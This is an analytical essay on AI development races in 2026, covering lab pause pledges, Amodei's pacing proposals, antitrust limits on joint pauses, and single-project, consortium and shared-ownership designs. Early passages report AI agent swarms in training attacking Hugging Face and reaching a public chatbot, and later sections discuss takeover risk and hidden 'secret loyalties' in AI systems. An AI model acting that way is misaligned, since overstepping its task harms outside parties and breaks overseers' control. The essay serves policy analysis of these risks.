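In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By June, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that a pause by one company alone would merely change which company was in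 front. Anthropic was reasoning like a player in a stag hunt, but it had not promised to slow down or pause, and at the time nobody had a way to verify that the others had stopped.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. They referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories included senior staff, but they could not commit their employers.

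The summer's pauses followed security failures. During a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, which had found less severe incidents in its own tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links that pause to further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

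These pauses are better evidence of slowing than any open letter, although the public knows about them mainly from the companies themselves. But they are weak evidence of mutual restraint, because a company has good reason to stop a training run that is attacking outsiders, whatever its rivals are doing.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed that companies slow down before the next failure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, behave in ways that safety researchers can usefully study. His plan had three steps:

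- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify compliance.

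Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the actual slowdown is in the second. The first step would give rivals some of the information that the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe need. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, responded favourably that day, but their replies contained no common speed limit, start date or penalty.

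Chinese state media saw the plan as an attempt to hold back competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily*, which called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism has some force, since Amodei wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, and he still supports export controls on China. A Chinese developer may reasonably doubt that it would share the benefits of restraint. But even if Amodei's motive is selfish, the danger could be real, and a catastrophe would hurt Chinese developers too. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but doesn't limit anybody's training.

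US President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". His view matters because Amodei's second step needs government help. Later in September, Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with leading AI companies that encouraged outside checks but did not require pacing.

### The proposals of late November

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pacing more generally. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. The government would also be able to block training or releases. Amodei wanted a law because he thought nothing else could ensure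 "universal compliance".

Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also imposed an experimental 14-day wait before a new model can work on its successor's capabilities, and moved more than 100 employees from capability research to safety and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page hostile to the plan, the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

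Anthropic could lose first place by delaying six weeks, since the median lead that Epoch AI measured was about seven weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it closer to deliberate pacing than the summer's pauses were. It resembles the path in Fudenberg and Koh's model where the leader waits for its rival. In the model, the rival also slows down once it has caught up, but it is not yet clear whether Anthropic's rivals will. If they don't, the effect may be limited, as Gan found for restraint by one developer.

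So far, releases don't show a general slowdown. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and thezvi's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. Release dates are an imperfect measure, because a company can release a model it trained months earlier while delaying the next one. For the same reason, outsiders may not see the effect of Anthropic's delay until well into 2027.

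OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and for developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Like Anthropic in June, it wants some assurance that caution will not merely give a rival the lead.

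OpenAI favours measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree in advance how much better they must become at monitoring their models before crossing each threshold. InfoCom reports that Pachocki also recognises that labs' perplexity scores are hard to compare and miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because it calculates them with internal code, so a rival that doubts OpenAI's honesty learns little from them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

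Embedded evaluators could supply more reliable information, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit them. Anthropic has begun working with some. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious shortcoming for a pacing arrangement, because rivals would worry about hidden research programmes.

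In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that Amodei's rules would amount to regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while makers of small custom models can't. Confining the rules to the most capable models would address much of this objection, but it would exempt small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Many safety advocates worry about those models.

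### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

American antitrust law may penalise competitors for making the kind of agreement that would keep them to a slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. A joint pause could count as one, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

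Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. A company's lawyers may still advise against taking the risk. A company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

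The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause in work on similar models:

| Design | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test can still stop another's work |
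| Developers formally agree to pause together | High | A court may treat it as a per se illegal limit on output |
| A statute requires every developer to pause | Low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but also help prove that the companies made an agreement. By the same reasoning, publishing safety research or its own capability measurements should carry less risk for a company, because publishing limits nobody's output and leaves rivals to decide how to respond. Private exchanges of commercially sensitive plans would be harder to defend.

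The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model might therefore be lawful. Neither firm signs anything, and each watches the other and decides that slowing down is in its own interest. But this is hard to tell apart from an agreement when chief executives discuss their intentions in public.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, and claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. They cite the replies to Amodei as the main evidence of coordination and the July employees' letter as an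 earlier sign of it. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down by itself.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he asked the government to mediate or to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning. He may have meant work that OpenAI would do alone, which is lawful, or joint action, which may not be.

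On the public record, the claim that the companies made an agreement looks weak. They endorsed a general direction without settling how much anyone would slow down, and Google and OpenAI went on releasing frontier models. That vagueness may help them in court, but it also makes their statements a poor basis for mutual restraint. In November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the case only as a new lawsuit. The lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, since companies may avoid precise commitments while it continues.

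The government could reduce the uncertainty without giving AI companies a general antitrust exemption, which Felstead opposes because real collusion is also a danger in such a concentrated industry. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that new guidance could say when a court should judge a safety pause under the rule of reason, though the guidance would not bind state attorneys general. A statute requiring developers to stop at defined capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem. It would also bind the developer least worried about a catastrophe, which no voluntary arrangement can do.

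## Would a single dominant developer be safer?

Rival developers find it hard to slow down together because none can be sure the others will do it, and American antitrust law may punish them for agreeing to. A developer with no close rival has neither problem. Its management can decide alone to stop for a year, and a court has little to object to because the developer made no agreement with a competitor.

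### The case for one developer

Models of racing support the idea that a single dominant developer would be safer. In Gan's model, a lone developer is as patient as a perfectly coordinated industry, because it has no need to hurry to beat a rival. It still weighs only its own gains and losses, so it may accept dangers that the public would refuse.

A single developer could also avoid duplicated work. Suppose three companies have 100 units of computing power each and put 50 into similar capability research. If they merged, they could run one such programme with 50 units and have 250 left for safety research and customers, compared with 150 across the three separate companies. The merged developer could instead keep all 150 units in capability research and pull further ahead of foreign rivals. Pooling therefore makes the project safer only if its managers put the saved computing power into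 safety research.

Inspectors would also have an easier job, with one organisation to visit and one set of training records to read. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could cheat by hiding new systems from each other, whereas a lone developer would have only the inspectors to hide them from. But inspectors could not check its claims against those of a competitor working on the same problems.

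### What a lead can buy

These benefits last only while no other developer is close behind. Even if every American developer had merged in August 2026, China's Moonshot would have been only about 4.4 months behind on Epoch's index.

Suppose the leading developer stops advancing capability for twelve months to do safety work while its nearest rival carries on. If the lead is two months, the rival catches up after two months and is ten months ahead when the safety work ends. The most capable system then belongs to a developer that may have skipped that work. A leader that starts eighteen months ahead is still six months ahead when it finishes the same work.

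The lead must therefore be at least as long as the pause, and longer if the rival speeds up in response. The table gives leads in months of progress at the rival's original speed.

| Lead at the start | Rival's speed | Rival draws level after | Leader's position after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Unchanged | 2 months | 10 months behind |
| 4.4 months | Unchanged | 4.4 months | 7.6 months behind |
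| 18 months | Unchanged | 18 months | 6 months ahead |
| 18 months | Doubled | 9 months | 6 months behind |

A leader can make its lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. At half speed it loses half a month of lead every month, so a two-month lead lasts four months and an eighteen-month lead lasts three years. This helps only if researchers can do the safety work on systems that are still changing.

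Forethought concludes, somewhat paradoxically by its own account, that faster American development now could reduce racing later, because a country with a longer lead can go more slowly. It thinks the most valuable time to slow down is between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the danger of losing control first becomes extreme and safety work is especially useful.

The plan could fail if the leader doesn't know how long its lead is or isn't willing to use it to pause. A government that merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

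### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote Forethought's note on this question in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. They define centralising as merging all Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. In practice "Western" means American, because they assume no other Western country will have a plausible AGI developer in time.

Hadshar and Davidson expect centralising to reduce racing at home, because no domestic competitor would remain. The reduction might be small if the alternative is several well-regulated developers. Competition also leads developers to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. They don't know whether these pressures outweigh the pressure to cut corners, or how well a government could regulate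 the companies. The United States has no law on pacing, so the well-regulated alternative is still hypothetical, as is a well-designed single project.

The effect on racing with China is less clear. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas, which could cancel the gain from pooling chips. If China merged its own developers in response, it might do so more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought's best guess is that the race would intensify. That guess could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete or if the American merger goes unusually smoothly.

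A single project would have fewer systems whose security could fail, more money to protect them and easier access to the government's best defences. But it would be a more tempting target, and foreign states might attack earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require them to have it. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project's model weights to be harder to steal but the motive to steal them to be stronger, and they can't tell which effect is larger. They think centralising is more likely to keep weights from weaker groups than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive.

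One reader of the note objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and employ more people who might leak secrets. This is true of any capability that all the projects have, because a thief needs only one copy. But if one developer is well ahead, the security of the most advanced system depends only on that developer.

Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that centralising AI development would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would get worse AI services. They also worry about *secret loyalties*, which are hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve its developer or a small group. Independent experts would have a better chance of exposing these.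 But competition can also leave them undetected, because a chief executive in a hurry has an excuse to skip the checks that would find them. How much centralising would add to the problem depends on how concentrated power would become among a few companies anyway, and on how well lawmakers designed the project.

An institution with unmatched power is worrying even if its leaders aren't wicked. People and organisations behave well partly because they depend on customers, allies, voters and courts. An institution that no longer needs them is free of that pressure, and it attracts people who want such freedom. Philosophers who understand freedom as *non-domination*, notably Philip Pettit, would add that a person with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind. On this view, even a benevolent AI monopoly does some harm, because everyone else depends on its goodwill.

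### How firm is the verdict against centralising?

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very uncertain about this, but says no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

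Whether a single developer would be safer depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose centralising would cut that risk by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Centralising would then do more good than harm only if the risk of losing control were above 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, it would remove 2 points of that risk and add 5 points of dictatorship risk, while at 50 per cent it would remove 10 points and still add 5. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of losing control below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do, and they have not modelled the trade-off. A reader who thinks AI takeover is likely could accept everything they say about power and still favour one project.

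The most interesting reply is that the paper overlooks the main benefit of centralising, which is that it would slow AI down a great deal. The reply's author gave the example of nuclear fusion, where he said many small projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won most of the funding for a single type of reactor, the tokamak, and progress became very slow. Another reader thought the causation ran the other way, and that fusion became centralised because it was hard. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a poor counterexample to the claim that centralising slows progress, because there was hardly any earlier Western effort for it to slow down.

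One of the note's authors replied that the point was reasonable, but that he did not favour bureaucracy that slows work indiscriminately and makes it less competent. If bureaucracy halves the speed of both capability and safety research, the project reaches each level of capability later but knows no more about controlling it. The delay gives society, including researchers outside the project, more time to prepare, but it also gives a foreign rival more time to catch up.

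Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. A good single project might do only the initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In a good version with several projects, developers might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. Both depend on a competent government, so a country that can't regulate several developers well would probably struggle to run a single project.

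### How a national project could provoke a rival

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that motivate such a race are also reasons against it.

They grant two of those assumptions for the sake of argument. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

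If both are true, a rival that sees the United States approaching superintelligence faces a threat to its existence. It can speed up its own project, steal the American research, or attack data centres and chip factories before the American project succeeds. Deterrence by sabotage relies on the threat of such attacks. Better American security makes theft harder but gives the rival more reason to attack, and concentrating the work in a few protected sites makes a single attack more effective. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

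They see three ways to avoid that danger, all unpromising. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no reason to race it. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to hide. Or the rival might prefer racing to fighting because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety work. An eighteen-month lead might reassure American officials, but it could also persuade Chinese officials that they must act soon.

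A superintelligence that gave its developer a decisive advantage would also be harder to control. To overpower every army and every competing AI, it would probably have to arrive in a sudden jump, because other states could match or interrupt a gradual rise. A sudden jump would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. And if the few people in charge of the system can defeat foreign armies, they can also overpower their own country's institutions, so they could end democracy in the United States even if Americans had joined the race to protect it.

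Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and the racer must get the 2 for the game to be a trust dilemma. With those numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to cooperate.

Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would be as bad for the United States as the disaster, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build. Cooperation is possible in both examples, but the trust it requires depends on payoffs that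 nobody knows.

The argument is strongest against a race for military dominance, and it is much weaker if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A government might even merge its companies purely for safety, but its rivals would have to decide whether to believe that, and the project would look much like one meant for conquest.

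### How one developer could become dominant

One company could outgrow its rivals as the rising cost of training reduces the number of developers, but Forethought argues that more than one could survive. If building AGI costs each developer $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion for it in total, two developers could split the sales and each make a profit of $25 billion. If customers would pay only $150 billion, only one developer could make a profit.

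A leading developer could become dominant faster if AI took over AI research and the leader's systems improved themselves more quickly than rivals could match. Forethought is very concerned about this but thinks governments could prevent it. They could supervise how the leader trains and uses its systems, or require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. These measures would weaken a monopoly, but selling weights would also shorten the lead that a careful developer might want to use for safety work, and would give more developers powerful models.

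A merger is another route, though antitrust law is an obstacle and the government would probably have to support it. A company can also stop competing without merging. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if the project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but the charter gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

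A company that kept this promise would leave the race at its most dangerous stage. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI. The trigger is also hard to apply when leads last only weeks. If Anthropic had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would probably have a similar chance and could say that nobody was ahead. Antitrust lawyers also warn against agreements to stop competing with a rival.

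OpenAI has since moved away from the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but Euronews (2026) noticed that the new principles do not mention stepping aside. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

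OpenAI now says that a single winner should be avoided. Euronews quotes Altman as saying that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and concluding that nobody should have the ring. In November OpenAI wrote that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company rejecting a race with a "sole winner". This position also serves OpenAI's interests, since it doesn't hold a secure lead.

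Nationalisation is the third route. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer argues against nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership. Nationalisation replaces a few rich owners, whom Ackerman has good reason to distrust, with a few officials who also command the police and the army.

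Public ownership need not produce a single project, since a government could own part of every AI company and leave them all competing. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick attacks Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of denouncing socialism. Stakes like these would give the government influence over each AI company, but the companies would have as much reason to race as before.

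### How a dominant developer could fail

A lone developer may make a mistake that nobody outside can catch. If its own tests miss a dangerous flaw one time in five, adding an equally good team that works independently would reduce the chance of missing it to one in 25, though a team with the same methods and blind spots would add nothing. Rivals provide some of this scrutiny without being asked, because they benefit from exposing each other's mistakes. A single project could set up its own review team, but the project's head could overrule or dissolve it. Safety would then depend heavily on who that person was, and some readers of Forethought's note feared that the president would appoint somebody who dismissed the danger.

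Teams inside the project may also race each other for chips, promotion or credit. Two teams with competing designs might each skip tests, fearing that management will choose whichever design works first. Managers can stop this by changing what they reward, which is easier than regulating separate companies. But they may welcome the rivalry if they are rushing to beat a foreign competitor.

A government or a small group could capture the project gradually. Officials might start by providing security and end by deciding who may use the systems. Executives might gain influence over the government as ministries came to rely on systems that only their company could supply. If officials and executives worked together, courts and legislators would have no comparable developer to turn to for independent advice.

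Finally, the project may lose its lead without knowing it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If a rival secretly copied the leader's best model, an eighteen-month lead could suddenly shrink to almost nothing, and the leader might begin twelve months of safety work believing it still had time.

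## Would a consortium or joint project work better?

A consortium is meant to let AI developers take their time, as a single project could, without putting one company or government in control. Each member can expect a share of the benefits and can object if another tries to take over. Whether this works depends on the terms, which differ widely between proposals.

### The designs

The usual slogan is a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of what this would be and identified five concepts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes part of the appeal to fixed costs that exceed the budgets of universities and even of some countries. It distinguishes three kinds of laboratory: one that trains frontier models,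 one that applies AI to public goods such as medical research, and one that only studies how to understand and control AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a laboratory of the last kind that would get access to models through agreements with leading developers. Such a laboratory could do research that companies neglect, but the companies would go on racing.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much stricter arrangement, in which MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power. Member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. MAGIC's researchers would first try to match existing systems with designs they could prove safe, and would stop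 if they couldn't. *Taking control* (2023) also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere. The 2023 proposal doesn't cover the politics of getting such a ban or the members' voting rules.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for a commercial precedent. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

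Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these terms to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to train models within it. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought accepts that in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses.

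The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders together 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that obeyed the training ban, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. With a majority of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision.

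The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks. Companies could buy shares, but without votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds mark by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement for the founders' agreement, which the draft treaty accompanying the proposal omits.

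In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping development in ordinary companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He prefers companies because property law already exists and investors trust it, whereas a treaty organisation would take years to set up. He also points out that an American national project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership.

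Wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders and favoured governments held 1 per cent of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders and governments would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but his model doesn't require it.

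A narrower design confines a single project to safety testing and *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The project would have a monopoly on pre-training but could do further training only as needed for those two tasks. More than five companies would adapt its model and sell the resulting products, which the project itself could not do. But models also gain a great deal of capability after pre-training, for example when developers teach them to reason at length, as OpenAI did with o1. Companies that received the same base model could therefore race at the later stage. The project would also have AI agents that do AI research, so its monitors would have to make sure it used them for nothing else.

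| Design | Owners | Votes | Who may train the most capable models | Who gets access | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN-like laboratory | Member states | Set by treaty | The laboratory, and companies too unless states ban them | Depends on the laboratory's purpose | Free to compete |
| MAGIC | Member states | Unspecified | MAGIC only | Members share the benefits | No large training runs, and restricted chips |
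| Forethought's project | US 52%, other founders 15%, the rest 33% | By equity, countries only | The project's contractors | Members, with restricted access for others that obey the ban | No AI trade if they train frontier models |
| Bostrom's companies | Investors worldwide | By class of share | One company or several | Customers, within the host's rules | May buy shares or build rivals |
| Pre-training monopoly | Unspecified | Unspecified | One project for pre-training | Companies that adapt and sell the model | Foreign rivals unaffected |

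### How a shared prize weakens the race

Joint ownership could end a race because a developer that profits from its rival's success has less reason to beat it. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each owns a share s of whatever the other wins. The winner keeps 1 − s of the prize and the loser collects s, so coming first is worth more than coming second by

100 × (1 − 2s)

Suppose also that either developer can skip a safety test. Skipping it raises that developer's chance of coming first by 10 percentage points but adds 2 points to the risk of a catastrophe in which each developer would lose 300. The developer therefore loses an average of 6 from the added risk, whatever the shares.

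| Share in the other's prize | Winner gets | Loser gets | Gain from coming first | Gain from skipping the test | Does skipping pay, at a cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 80 | 8 | Yes |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 60 | 6 | Break-even |
| 30% | 70 | 30 | 40 | 4 | No |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | No |

A share of just over 20 per cent is enough here, well short of a full merger. When there are more developers, each must give away more of its prize in total. If each of N developers holds a share s of every other's prize, the gain from coming first is 100 × (1 − Ns). To eliminate that gain, two developers must each give away half of their prize, and five must each give away 80 per cent.

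One-sided stakes work only half as well as mutual ones. If China owned a share s of an American project and Americans owned none of China's, China's gain from coming first would be 100 × (1 − s), and it would need a 40 per cent stake to break even. Bostrom suggests that a company might let any single country hold up to about 20 per cent. Under Forethought's plan, half of the reserved equity is divided equally among countries and half by population, so China would receive roughly 0.9 per cent if it obeyed the training ban without joining. That stake might count as a gesture of fairness, but it would barely change China's incentive to race. To get a larger one, China would have to join and buy shares.

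Some of the prize may also be impossible to share. If 40 of the 100 is power or prestige that only the winner enjoys, each developer needs a third of the other's profits instead of a fifth. If that part is worth more than 60, no division of the profits will stop them from skipping the test. Bostrom acknowledges that a financial stake would not make America's rivals abandon their own projects now, though it might reduce their urgency.

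The stake must also belong to the people who decide how fast to develop AI. Large asset managers already own shares in both Google and Meta, and this has not visibly slowed either company. Bostrom hopes that political and business leaders who had invested their own money would oppose a reckless race or a seizure. But a president who wanted to be remembered for winning might care little about dividends. Competitors that bought large stakes in each other would also attract antitrust scrutiny.

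### Sharing discoveries with a laggard

A leader can also share knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between two states in their preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*. In their model, the leading state gives the other technology in exchange for restraint.

In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery has some immediate benefit. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both know, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of those only it knows. Any discovery may also be the one that produces transformative AI. From then on, the winner gains and the loser is harmed in every period.

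Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, the deal ends permanently and they go back to competing. The laggard receives tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to arrive first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

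If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the deal or give up. If they are worth more, it will keep racing however far behind it is, unless the leader offers something better. For some of these values, when the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead sees little danger in a race and keeps its discoveries to itself.

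In Stafford and Trager's main example, each period of research has a 40 per cent chance of yielding a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive, so a single researcher would need 25 periods on average to make a decisive one. The deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead, or about five periods of work. The laggard defects at a gap of one, and the leader defects at three or more. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 per period, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the states race at any gap.

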